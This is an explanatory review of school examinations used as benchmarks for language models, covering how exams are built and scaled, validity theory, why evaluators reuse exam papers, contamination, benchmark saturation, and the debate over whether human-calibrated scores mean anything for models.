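# School examinations as tests for language models: what they offer and whether the scores stay valid

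## What a school examination is built to measure, and what "valid" means

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer or continue the text a user gives it. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these programs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks consist of questions that examiners wrote for school students' national tests, university entrance papers or competitions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 38.2% took at least part of their tasks from human exams or other existing sources.

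Students' results on a benchmark's source exam, the original school examination, have a fairly well understood meaning because the people who made it usually spent years working out what a given mark indicates about a student. They did not do that work for language models, so it is an open question whether a model's score has any of the same meaning. Answering it takes a few ideas from educational measurement, the field that studies tests and their scores.

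### How an examination is made

England's tests for eleven-year-olds are a good example because the government agency that develops them publishes its methods. The Standards and Testing Agency's *Test development handbook 2024* covers the tests in mathematics, reading, and grammar, punctuation and spelling. Their purpose is to find out what pupils have achieved against the national curriculum, and that purpose determines the construct, which is the knowledge or skill that a test should measure. For each subject, the agency then writes a framework that lists the content a test may cover, the kinds of thinking it may demand, and the balance of marks between them. Test makers often call the plan for that balance a blueprint. A paper of about an hour can sample only a small part of the curriculum, and the blueprint keeps that sample in proportion so that a teacher can treat a mark on one paper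 as information about the subject.

Outside agencies or the agency's own staff then write the items. An item is one scored question, along with its marking rule and any answer options or material it asks about. About 60 pupils from at least two schools try each new item, and researchers interview some of them. Panels of teachers, subject specialists and experts on special needs review the wording. Around 300 pupils then sit the item in a first large trial and around 1,000 in a second, at the same point in the school year as the real test. In both trials, coders record which answer each pupil gave, so the agency learns how pupils go wrong as well as how often. Some predictable items, such as simple arithmetic, skip the early stages. The process takes two to three years.

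After the second large trial, staff should not change an item, because a change could affect how pupils perform and make the trial data unreliable. The agency permits small edits when necessary, such as changing a child's name in a question, and then monitors the live results for any effect. This rule matters for benchmarks because turning an item into a prompt for a model usually takes larger edits.

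About 600,000 pupils sit the tests each year, and more than 4,000 markers score them. Before starting on an item, a marker has to score five to eight sample answers to the required standard. Later, the marker's work is checked using answers in the queue that already have an agreed mark, which the marker cannot see.

Raw marks mean little without a scale. In 2016, panels of teachers worked through booklets that listed the available marks in order of difficulty. They looked for the point at which a pupil who only just met the expected standard would have a two-thirds chance of earning the mark. This set the thresholds at 21 marks out of 50 in reading and 60 out of 110 in mathematics. Every later paper is a little easier or harder than the 2016 one, so each year a representative sample of pupils also takes a secret common test, and statisticians use the results to find the equivalent threshold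 on the new paper.

Other tests show how a student compares with other students. Before such a test goes live, test makers try the finished version on a large representative sample of pupils to provide national benchmarks, according to *How are tests developed?* by NFER, an English educational research organisation. The sample represents the norm group, the population of test takers used to interpret a score or percentile. A student at the 80th percentile has done better than 80% of the norm group, so the percentile has no meaning without that group. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make this dependence their main objection to giving human tests to AI systems. They argue that anyone using a test outside its original population would first have to show measurement invariance, which means that an item relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group compared.

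### One item and its numbers

In an invented item for eleven-year-olds, a table gives a town's rainfall as 60 mm in January, 50 mm in February, 30 mm in March and 75 mm in April. The pupil has to find how much more rain fell in April than in March, and the options are 45 mm, 105 mm, 75 mm and 15 mm.

The table is the stimulus, a term that also covers a passage, figure or map. The right answer is 45 mm, and the other three options are distractors. A good distractor is the answer a pupil would reach by making a particular mistake. Here a pupil who adds the two months gets 105, one who reads off April gets 75, and one who compares April with January gets 15.

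Suppose that 200 pupils try the item and 130 choose 45 mm. The item facility, the share of test takers who answer correctly, is 130/200 = 0.65. If the pupils are then ranked by their score on the rest of the test, and 85 of the top 100 and 45 of the bottom 100 got the item right, the difference, 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40, is a simple measure of discrimination, which is how well the item separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. The Standards and Testing Agency uses the correlation between the score on the item and the total score on all the other items for the same purpose. A value below zero usually points to a fault, such as a wrong answer key or a second defensible answer that only the best pupils notice. A value near zero may also point to a fault, or may just mean that nearly everybody got the item right.

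Both figures depend on the item and on the group of people who take it. If adults took the same item, its facility might rise to 0.98 and its discrimination would drop to almost zero. Neither figure can be calculated from one model's single answer. To compare items taken by different groups of students, test makers use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's properties.

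### Certifying, selecting and monitoring

Examinations that look alike can serve different purposes. Some certify what a student has learned, such as the GCSEs that students in England take at about age 16. Their marks should reflect how well a student knows the material on the syllabus. An item that nearly every candidate answers correctly is not defective if it covers something students had to learn.

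Universities mainly use entrance examinations, such as China's gaokao, to select students. They have to rank candidates who have mostly studied the same material, so examiners have good reason to prefer questions that separate strong candidates from slightly weaker ones. Examiners then give little space to a topic that every candidate has mastered, however important it is. A high score is therefore good evidence that a candidate ranks well among the others, and somewhat weaker evidence that the candidate has covered the subject.

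Another purpose of testing is to monitor a school system. The best-known survey of this kind is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for 15-year-olds. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that more than 760,000 students from 91 countries and economies represented about 33 million in the 2025 round. Students do not revise for the test, and the results do not affect their grades.

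A survey like PISA needs far more questions than one student could answer in a sitting, so each student gets only some of them, and different students get different ones. This measures a country well but any one student only roughly. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* describes how analysts combine item response theory with students' answers to a background questionnaire to estimate a probability distribution for each student's proficiency, then draw several "plausible values" from it. They use these values to describe whole populations, not to report individual students' results. The percentage of published PISA items that a language model answers correctly is therefore not a point on the PISA scale.

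In practice the purposes overlap. Parents learn from the English tests how their child is doing, and the government also uses the tests to hold schools to account. Each use has to be justified separately.

### Validity belongs to a use of the score

Specialists in measurement mostly think that "Is this test valid?" is a badly put question. In 1995 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what the scores mean, which depends on the people who respond and the setting as well as on the items. The field's main reference work is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes jointly with the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Psychological Association (APA). The 2014 edition similarly defines validity as the degree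 to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use.

Shepard (2016) defends this wording as real progress after a century of disagreement, and stresses that it treats interpretation and use as one idea rather than two separate steps. An example from the *Standards* shows why use matters. A school district tests young children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may well predict how children would do in kindergarten, and if they do, the district can read them as a forecast. But the forecast would not support a further claim that turning low scorers away is best for the children, because the low scorers may be the ones who would gain most from attending.

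The *Standards* also require evidence from anyone who proposes to interpret or use a test in a way its developer has not supported. The Standards and Testing Agency bases the case for its own tests on five claims, including that the tests represent the national curriculum and that pupils' performance is comparable across schools. An evaluator who gives the same papers to a language model and reports how well it reads is proposing a new interpretation, and cannot rely on the agency's case to support it.

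All of the 2014 edition was written with human test takers in mind. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the group that will revise it. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents asked for the new text to address AI and machine learning.

### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards* sort validity evidence by its source, of which there are five. Most uses of a test require evidence from more than one source, but not every use requires all five. Strong evidence for one part of the validity argument does not make up for a gap in another.

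Evidence from test content is about how well the items match the construct. Experts might assign each item to a part of the syllabus and judge whether the whole set is representative. For a model, the question is whether a benchmark's items still represent the construct in the claim. Bean and colleagues give the example of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary school students that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model calculates with awkward numbers.

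Response processes are what test takers do to reach an answer. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, it matters whether students reason or apply a routine that happens to fit the items. To find out, researchers interview students, time their responses or track their eye movements. Schleicher reports a rise in "hasty reading", meaning fast and wrong answers, in PISA, which suggests that a low reading score may partly reflect a lack of effort. For a model, the question is whether it worked out the answer from the stimulus or reached it another way, such as by recalling the item.

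Internal structure is about how scores on the items relate to one another. If a test measures one ability, students who do well on some items should tend to do well on the rest. Analysts also look for differential item functioning (DIF), where test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. The Standards and Testing Agency checks for DIF between boys and girls, and between pupils with and without English as an additional language. It flags items that show a difference, but calls them biased only once someone has found a substantive explanation. For language models, this evidence would show whether item scores relate to one another across many models in the same way as they do across students.

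Scores should also relate to other variables in the way the construct implies. Scores on a multiple-choice reading test should correlate strongly with scores on essays about the same kind of text, and less strongly with scores on a test of logical reasoning. If a university uses the test for admission, scores should predict later grades. A model's exam score would likewise need to relate to its performance on other tasks that require the same skill.

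The last source of evidence is the consequences of testing. If a ministry promises that a test will improve teaching, someone has to check whether it does. Unwanted consequences count against validity only when we can trace them to a flaw in what the scores measure; otherwise they are a matter for policy. For a language model, the evidence would be whether decisions based on its score, such as choosing it as a tutor, turn out as people expected from the score.

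### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick names two main threats to the meaning of a score and says that both are present in every assessment. One is construct under-representation, which occurs when a test leaves out part of what it should measure. For example, a reading test has this problem if it contains only short stories but the school uses the score to judge how well students read textbooks and newspaper articles too.

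Construct-irrelevant variance is score differences caused by something the test should not measure. When a science question is written in long, difficult sentences, students who know the science but read poorly lose marks, and their science scores come out too low. Students who already know a reading passage well can answer from memory, so their scores are too high as a measure of comprehension. The nearest equivalent of this last case for a language model is contamination, where its training data included test items or close copies of them.

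Exam makers spend much of their effort on this problem. Reviewers at the Standards and Testing Agency look for unintended ways a pupil might understand a question. They also compare the wrong options with the right answer in length and wording, since an option that stands out can give the answer away. The reviewers have pupils in mind, so they can miss a cue that no eleven-year-old would notice.

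What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Messick's example is skill in explaining mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". A heavy reading load spoils a test of subject knowledge but does no harm if the aim is to predict success in work that requires both reading and subject knowledge. A model that misreads a blurred graph in a chemistry item may still know the chemistry, but the lost mark is informative to someone who wants help with a photographed worksheet.

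## Why evaluators of language models use school examinations

Computer scientists were giving machines school examinations well before today's language models existed. In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot project, led by the mathematician Noriko Arai, to build a program that could pass the entrance examination of the University of Tokyo ("Todai" for short). By 2016 the program was scoring better than roughly 80% of the students who sat the same mock examination, but that was not enough for Todai. The team gave up the original goal, largely because the program did badly on questions that required it to understand longer texts.

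The Allen Institute for AI built Aristo, a system for answering science questions, and tested it on the Regents examinations that New York State sets for its schools. In 2016, the best entry in a public competition run by the institute answered about 59% of eighth-grade science questions correctly. In 2019, Aristo scored over 90% on the eighth-grade Regents questions and over 83% on the twelfth-grade ones. The 2019 scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, so they leave out everything a student had to draw, write or read from a diagram.

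Researchers designed Todai Robot and Aristo around examinations. Later researchers wanted to compare general-purpose language models, and examinations were a convenient source of questions. The best-known benchmark of this kind is MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, drawn from human exams at levels from primary school to professional practice, according to *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025). AGIEval followed in 2023 with questions from admission and qualification tests, including the gaokao and the American SAT.

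*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) lists several exam sets for particular languages and school systems. RACE (2017) uses English tests for Chinese school students, EXAMS (2020) has high-school questions in 16 languages, and GAOKAO-Bench, C-Eval and JEEBench (all 2023) take questions from Chinese and Indian examinations.

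### How common the practice is

The best available count is the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 specialists then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Each paper was coded by one specialist using a long questionnaire, which allowed several answers about where a benchmark's items came from. Only a third of the benchmarks had a single source. Builders wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused older benchmarks for 42.6%, and generated items with a language model for 31.2%.

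The paper describes its 38.2% figure for exams in two ways. In the results, it is the share of benchmarks that used human exams and other pre-existing sources, with older benchmarks counted separately. In the recommendations, it is the share that reuse data from previous benchmarks or human exams. The second description can't be right if 42.6% reused older benchmarks, so the reviewers probably counted the first. If so, 38.2% is an upper limit on the use of human exams, and the share using school exams must be lower, because human exams also include tests for doctors and lawyers.

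Bean and colleagues also looked at how builders chose their items. They found that 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is readily accessible. Downloading every past exam paper that a ministry has posted would be a clear case. They report that "another 27.0%" used it as part of their method, though elsewhere in the paper 27.0% appears to be the total. Just over half of the papers they reviewed (53.4%) presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones could count as evidence.

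These percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply. For 46 of the papers, a second specialist answered the questionnaire independently. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two specialists reached 0.56 on the source of the items, 0.31 on evidence of validity and only 0.12 on sampling. The finding that reusing exams is common is therefore fairly reliable, much more so than any estimate of how many benchmarks sampled their items badly.

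### What attracts builders to exams

Many benchmark builders first cite the quality of the questions. Godoy (2025), in *Alvorada-Bench*, compiled 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian university entrance examinations set between 1981 and 2025, and pointed to the decades of expert review, statistical checks and student responses behind them. This is an advantage over questions that a few researchers write in a month. But the amount of checking varies by examination. A board that writes a secret paper every year for one university may be unable to hold trials like those for England's tests. Published papers can also contain errors, and copying them can introduce more. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) describes two benchmarks made from Korean professional licensing exams. The builders had to remove several kinds of error before they would call the items reliable.

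With an official answer key, the builder of a benchmark doesn't have to decide which answers are right. Godoy could match each question to its key automatically. Official answers aren't always available, though. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, made two Greek benchmarks, one from the entrance exams of selective state schools and one from the national university entrance exams. For the school exams, they found no solutions to some of the 2014 and 2018 papers, and they dropped the essays because there were no official answers. For the university exams, they used solutions published by a federation of private tutors, which may well be correct but don't have the standing of an examining board's key.

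Marking written answers requires a marking scheme as well as an expected answer. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses the written papers of two Brazilian universities, which publish expected answers but no scheme that a program could apply. A language model, Sabiá-4, therefore split each expected answer into separate points. For example, a question about the role of the molecule ATP in muscle contraction has three points: ATP supplies the energy, the cross-bridges between two proteins detach, and the proteins are actin and myosin. An answer with two of the three gets 6.67 out of 10. Sabiá-4, which was also one of the 21 models tested, then marked all the answers, including its own. On a sample of 200 verdicts, it agreed with one human reviewer 89.5% of the time and with the other 87.0%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly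 lenient. This is good enough for a rough ranking, but the expected answer affects the score only through a scheme that a language model wrote.

Exams also cover many subjects. A small team would struggle to write good questions on both nutrition and international law, and MMLU has both. The coverage usually shrinks when builders remove questions that can't be put in a text prompt. For *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Darģis, Bārzdiņš and colleagues (2024) took Latvia's 2023 school-leaving exams in five subjects, left out questions with pictures or complex formulas, and ended up with 72 multiple-choice questions. Even a full set of subjects covers a curriculum rather than the tasks people give language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

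For languages other than English, the main attraction of school examinations is often that the questions are already in the language. The alternative, translating an English benchmark, introduces errors. Darģis and colleagues cite an experiment with a machine-translated Latvian MMLU, in which manually correcting the translation of a small set of social science questions raised one model's score by 3 percentage points and another's by 9. Even with good translation, some questions would be out of place. Godoy gives the example of SAT questions about financial aid, which mean little in a country where university is free.

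Some evidence suggests that native exams reveal differences an English test would miss. Kyriazi and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, with a version that other researchers had adapted to Greek. On open-ended questions about the Greek language from the school entrance exams, the adapted model scored 77.5% and the original 56.2%. The adapted model also beat two models three to four times its size by less than three points, but the larger models were far ahead in mathematics. However, the part of an exam that depends on local knowledge can be fairly small. Reviewers of the Brazilian written papers tagged only 54 of the 395 questions as requiring knowledge of Brazil, and most of the rest covered science, mathematics and history that schools teach in many countries.

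New exam papers appear every year, which matters because a model may have seen the old ones in training. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) tests models on a newly set paper from South Korea's university entrance examination, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), and calls this a "zero-data-leakage" setting. A new paper has this advantage only until the next models are trained, and its date alone doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the material. *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark of international science olympiads for school students, includes papers from July 2026 and models from May, but does not treat this as proof, because the researchers don't know when the training data ended for the exact versions they tested.

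New papers every year also make scores hard to compare across years, because benchmark builders usually have nothing like England's secret common test to link one year's paper to the next. If a new model scores three points more on the 2026 paper than an older model scored on the 2025 paper, the 2026 paper may have been easier. Running both models on both papers solves this, but the newer model may have seen the 2025 paper in training.

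### Student results, cost and public appeal

Published student results let benchmark builders compare models with humans without recruiting anyone. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues had any human baseline. Takami and colleagues had an unusually good one from Japan's National Assessment of Academic Ability, which nearly all ninth-graders take. The authorities publish the questions, the answers and reports on how students responded, with the wrong answers sorted into types. About 930,000 students sat the 2022 papers, and on average they answered 49.7% of the science questions, 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 69.3% of the Japanese questions correctly. The education ministry still publishes results each year. News On Japan's *National Academic Test Shows Persistent Writing Challenges in Japanese* covers those for 2026, released in July.

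However, the whole 2022 assessment for that grade contains only 44 questions. The models' scores are much less precise than the student figures, because each score depends on a few questions while the student figures come from a very large number of students. Only four of the mathematics questions are multiple-choice. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got all four right and its successor GPT-5 got three, so a single question puts the older model 25 percentage points ahead. Many boards also publish much less than Japan's does. Godoy had to take the student averages for one of the Brazilian exams from a separate study.

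Exams are cheap to use because a ministry or university has already paid to have the questions written, checked and printed, and the papers are often free to download. Multiple-choice answers cost almost nothing to mark. For the written Brazilian papers, Santos and colleagues paid only $0.63 to have a language model describe every image in their dataset. Human work is more expensive. Four people had to check 470 candidate questions to correct scanning errors and remove duplicates. In the 2024 Latvian study, Darģis and colleagues had a linguist mark one essay from each of five models, and reported that such marking takes too many resources to do often. They also tried using language models as markers, but the scores varied widely between runs and did not correlate with the linguist's. The agreement in the Brazilian study suggests that automatic marking has improved since then, although the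 tasks were different.

Finally, evaluators use school exams because people are familiar with them. Darģis and colleagues call the exams a "relatable point of reference", which lets readers compare models with what they expect of a school leaver. Nearly everyone has an idea of what it takes to do well in a final exam, whereas hardly anyone outside the field knows whether 60% on a specialist benchmark is good. This is also why newspapers run such tests themselves. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) tried three AI systems on the November 2026 CSAT, and one answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly.

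Because school examinations are familiar, a reader who sees only the scores may not notice how the model's test differed from a student's. The reporter's 46 mathematics questions include every elective, while a student chooses one elective and answers 30. The reporter's test also left out the English listening questions. In Godoy's comparison with Brazilian students on the 2024 national exam, all 20 models beat the student average in humanities, natural sciences and languages, but only the students had to answer questions with a graph, map or diagram.

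### Little room left at the top

A test made for students may be too easy to distinguish between strong models. In August 2025, Godoy ran 20 models on the 4,515 Brazilian questions, using three prompt styles for each. OpenAI's o3-pro scored highest with 94.63%, followed by o3 with 94.55%. This gap of 0.08 percentage points is well within the sampling error of about 0.3 points on either score, so the results don't show which of the two is better. A later model could gain only about 240 questions' worth of marks over o3-pro, and some of those may be out of reach because of faults in the questions or the answer key.

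The benchmark still distinguished weaker models well, since the lowest score was 60.49%. The harder exam papers also left more room for improvement. Average accuracy across all 20 models was 86.2% on the national exam, but 68.1% and 61.4% on the papers of two selective engineering institutes.

Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this with a saturation index in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. The index is exp(−R²), so it is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its error and close to 0 when the gap is relatively large. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions.

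In Godoy's results, for example, the fifth-best model scored 91.50%, 3.13 points below the best. Taking the square root of 4,515, about 67, as the number of questions gives a standard error of 4.4 points, an R of 0.72 and an index of about 0.60, which counts as moderate saturation. Using all 4,515 questions would reduce the standard error to about 0.5 points and the index to practically zero. So in August 2025 the set still separated the best model from the fifth-best, if not from the second-best.

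Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, including MMLU, AGIEval, C-Eval and RACE, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Older ones tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, so this is weak evidence. An exam benchmark is hard to make both large and new, because a single new exam paper has few questions, and collecting thousands means going back through decades of old papers that models have probably seen.

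More recent scores are higher. On the written Brazilian papers, which should be harder than multiple choice, Santos and colleagues found the top five models within 0.27 points of each other on a ten-point scale, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 9.10. In Jung's November 2026 CSAT test, Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, got all 74 questions right. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right, and the free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. This was not a controlled ranking, since settings and the use of tools differed, but the test cannot distinguish a model with a perfect score from a better one.

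Language models now also score highly in competitions for the strongest school students. In *ScienceArena*, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89.5% in physics, 86.3% in chemistry and 95.1% in biology. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported full marks for their models at the top international mathematics contest in 2026, the first by any AI, according to Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*.

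Developers have reacted by reporting scores on other tests. Several leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no MMLU score (*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, 2026). School exams are still useful for testing smaller models and less common languages. Kyriazi and colleagues tested four models on the closed questions of the Greek university papers, and the scores ranged from 49.5% to 72.5%.

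Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, scores near the ceiling may mean that models can now do the task. People read high marks in a certifying exam the same way. This saturation is a problem when evaluators use the same exam to rank models, or when nobody has established what task it tests.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to get more out of saturated questions by looking at how models solve them. It took questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly, and kept only the correct solutions by newer models. A language model compared these solutions in pairs, and the paper used the judgements to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. Across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, this cut the average squared error about fivefold compared with assuming that every new model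 was as good as the average earlier one. The method was less dependable in mathematics, where the questions included AIME problems written for school students. For models from early 2026, it did no better there than the simple assumption. It also badly underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering.

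## The arguments over what a model's exam score means

Before any machine did well on a school science exam, computer scientists were already arguing about what a good score would mean. Clark and Etzioni (2016), from the institute that built Aristo, made the fullest case for exams in *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* They proposed standardized tests as one part of a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They wanted a test with clear scoring, a range of difficulty, no easy tricks for passing it, and an ambitious but reachable goal. School exams seemed to meet these conditions. They also required the machine to take the questions exactly as printed, so that nobody could make them easier by rewording them.

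They particularly liked the range of difficulty. In New York's science exam for nine- and ten-year-olds, one question is which of four objects conducts electricity best, and a program can look up that an iron nail does. Another is which of four examples shows an organism taking in nutrients. The answer is a girl eating an apple, which a program is unlikely to find written down anywhere, so it has to combine the facts that eating takes in nutrients and that apples contain them. In a harder question, a student puts one of two identical plants near a sunny window and the other in a dark room, and the test taker has to say what the experiment is testing. That takes some grasp of how experiments work, as well as the knowledge that a dark room has no light. At the time, Aristo's scores fell as the school grade rose. On multiple-choice questions without diagrams, it averaged 75% in fourth grade,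 63% in eighth and 41% in twelfth.

Clark and Etzioni wrote that a computer that passed the exam would "not necessarily" be intelligent. But they thought it would have several skills that people associate with intelligence, such as handling language and using common sense, because they saw no way to score well without them. They added that it would be startling if existing data-driven methods were enough, given more data and computing power. Something close to this has happened. The best language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, now get nearly full marks on much harder exams. Either the models have these skills or the questions never required them, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

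### What examiners leave out

Two years earlier, Davis (2014) had argued in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* that exams are a poor test of whether a machine understands science. Examiners write for people, so they concentrate on what people find hard and leave out whatever "any fool knows". They also have a statistical reason to leave out such questions, because an item that every pupil answers correctly has a discrimination of zero, meaning it does not separate stronger pupils from weaker ones.

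The omission does no harm when the test-takers are students, because anyone who has mastered school physics also knows that a watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag. Davis argues that nobody can assume a machine has this everyday knowledge. A program could conceivably handle the equations of general relativity while lacking any knowledge of how things work in the ordinary world.

To see how much everyday knowledge exams require, Davis sorted the questions in a practice paper for the SAT physics test. Only eight of the 75 needed any knowledge of the real world, and most of those needed very little. The one that needed the most described a ring hanging from a chain in an aeroplane with its blinds down, and candidates had to realise that the cabin floor is parallel to the wings. Examiners may have a good reason to avoid such questions, since this one could favour students who have flown. Only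 one question required candidates to combine two areas of physics, and its intended answer was wrong. It described two charged masses that stay a fixed distance apart because their repulsion balances gravity. The answer key said both charges were positive, but both could equally be negative.

Almost every question on New York's fourth-grade science exam drew on everyday knowledge. However, only 13 of the 45 questions in 2014 were about physics, and some were badly made. One question listed a city's noon temperatures on four successive Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and pupils had to predict the next. The expected answer was 54, which a program could find by continuing the number sequence but not by modeling real weather. Davis's counts are rough, because one person did the sorting and used a strict standard for what counted as real-world knowledge.

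Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test common sense indirectly. In one question, a student reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking, and the test taker has to say which property the student can most likely identify. Choosing shape over colour requires knowing that people can feel an object's shape but have to look to see its colour. They also warned that researchers who write commonsense questions by hand may build in their own idea of common sense.

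This reply shows how a person would reach the answer, but a program may get there another way. For instance, pupils have to pick the best surface for a roller-skating race, and Davis suspected that a program could do it by checking which surface appears most often in web pages about such races. Researchers can settle this by giving the easy questions directly to a machine that passes the exam. Aristo's builders later did so with the version that scored over 90% on eighth-grade science. It correctly answered 94% of a set of invented questions containing the word "not", but only 6% of questions about how many objects a person was holding, although hardly any pupil who can pass that exam has trouble counting to three. Guessing would have given about 25%, and Aristo did worse partly because it kept choosing "three".

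Aristo's failures are weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but the method still works. In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, Davis (2015) recommended deliberately writing such questions about time, causality, the human body or pointless scenarios.

Examiners also leave out work that students could do, but only slowly, which is why the AIME uses convenient numbers. A triangle problem might require the square root of 13² − 5², which is exactly 12. With sides of 13.7 and 5.3 the method would be the same, but the candidate would spend several more minutes finding the square root of 159.6. Leaving out this arithmetic matters little when testing students, because a student who can find the method can also do the longer calculation, given time or a calculator. A language model can find the method and still fail at the arithmetic, and Bean and colleagues wrote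 in 2025 that models struggle with larger numbers. This is less serious in uses where the model has a calculator.

In both cases the gap is harmless for students because people who have the skills an exam tests tend to have the skills it leaves out. Examiners' long experience with students supports that assumption, but they have no such experience with machines.

### Tests that people calibrated on people

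This kind of difference is the basis of Sühr and colleagues' general objection to giving language models human tests. They point out that a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm might display a number, even though the robot has no pulse. They think a language model's score on a human test can be meaningless in the same way.

Their argument rests on how psychologists make a test. Psychologists start with a theory of a trait, then try out items on a sample from a particular population to estimate how strongly each item reflects that trait. They use the scores to describe people from that population and predict their behaviour only after this step. A language model that takes the finished test also gets a score, but the estimates that give the score its meaning all came from testing people.

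Reading a model's score as a measure of a human trait can go wrong in two ways. The test items may relate to the trait differently in models than in humans, so that the same score indicates a different level of the trait. Or the trait may not describe models at all, since psychologists derived it from the behaviour of humans, who have bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues call it an ontological error to interpret the score as the human trait before anyone has validated the test for models.

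*Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* applies the same standard to medical trainees that critics apply to language models. Evidence that an exam identifies which medical students are ready to pass a paediatrics placement is not enough to justify using it to license doctors for independent practice.

The formal version of the argument begins with a simple model of the score on one item:

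X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the test taker's true, unobservable level of the trait. For a reading question worth 10 marks, ξ could be reading ability, measured in standard deviations from the student average. α is the expected mark for an average student (ξ = 0). The loading, λ, is the number of marks by which the expected score rises for each additional standard deviation of ability. It equals the covariance of X and ξ divided by the variance of ξ. The error term, ε, covers everything else that affects the mark, such as luck or a lapse of attention.

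Measurement invariance is the condition

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here g is the test taker's group, either students or models. F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives, for every possible mark, the probability of scoring that mark or less. The vertical bar means "given". So once you know a test taker's ability, also knowing the group does not change your prediction of the score. One group may read far better than the other, but a student and a model of equal ability must have the same probability of each mark on the item. In the linear model, α, λ and the distribution of ε must therefore be the same in both groups.

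Suppose, with invented numbers, that students' marks follow X = 6 + 1.5ξ + ε and models' marks follow X = 8 + 0.5ξ + ε. Ignoring the error, a student with 7.5 marks is one standard deviation above the student average on ξ (6 + 1.5 = 7.5), while a model with the same mark is one standard deviation below it (8 − 0.5 = 7.5). An evaluator who used the students' equation for the model would place it at about the 84th percentile of students instead of about the 16th.

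A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match. If models followed X = 8 + 1.5ξ + ε, an extra 1.5 marks would mean the same gain in ability in both groups, but equal marks would still not mean equal ability. The straight line is a simplification. An item marked only right or wrong needs a curve that stays between 0 and 1, as in item response theory, but the condition on F is the same.

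To show what a failure looks like, Sühr and colleagues used a personality questionnaire. One item states that the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In an earlier sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. For standardized scores, the squared loading is the share of the variance that the trait explains, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and none of its loadings on the five personality traits reached the researchers' threshold of 0.30.

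This is weaker evidence about exams than about personality tests. The human answers came from 470 people, while GPT-4's came from one model and varied only because it chooses its words partly at random. Its answers to 18 of the 60 statements did not vary, and the researchers had to leave those statements out. A personality item also has no right answer, whereas an answer to a chemistry question is right or wrong whoever gives it. Finding out whether invariance fails for exam items requires comparing models' answers with students' on those items, as other researchers have done.

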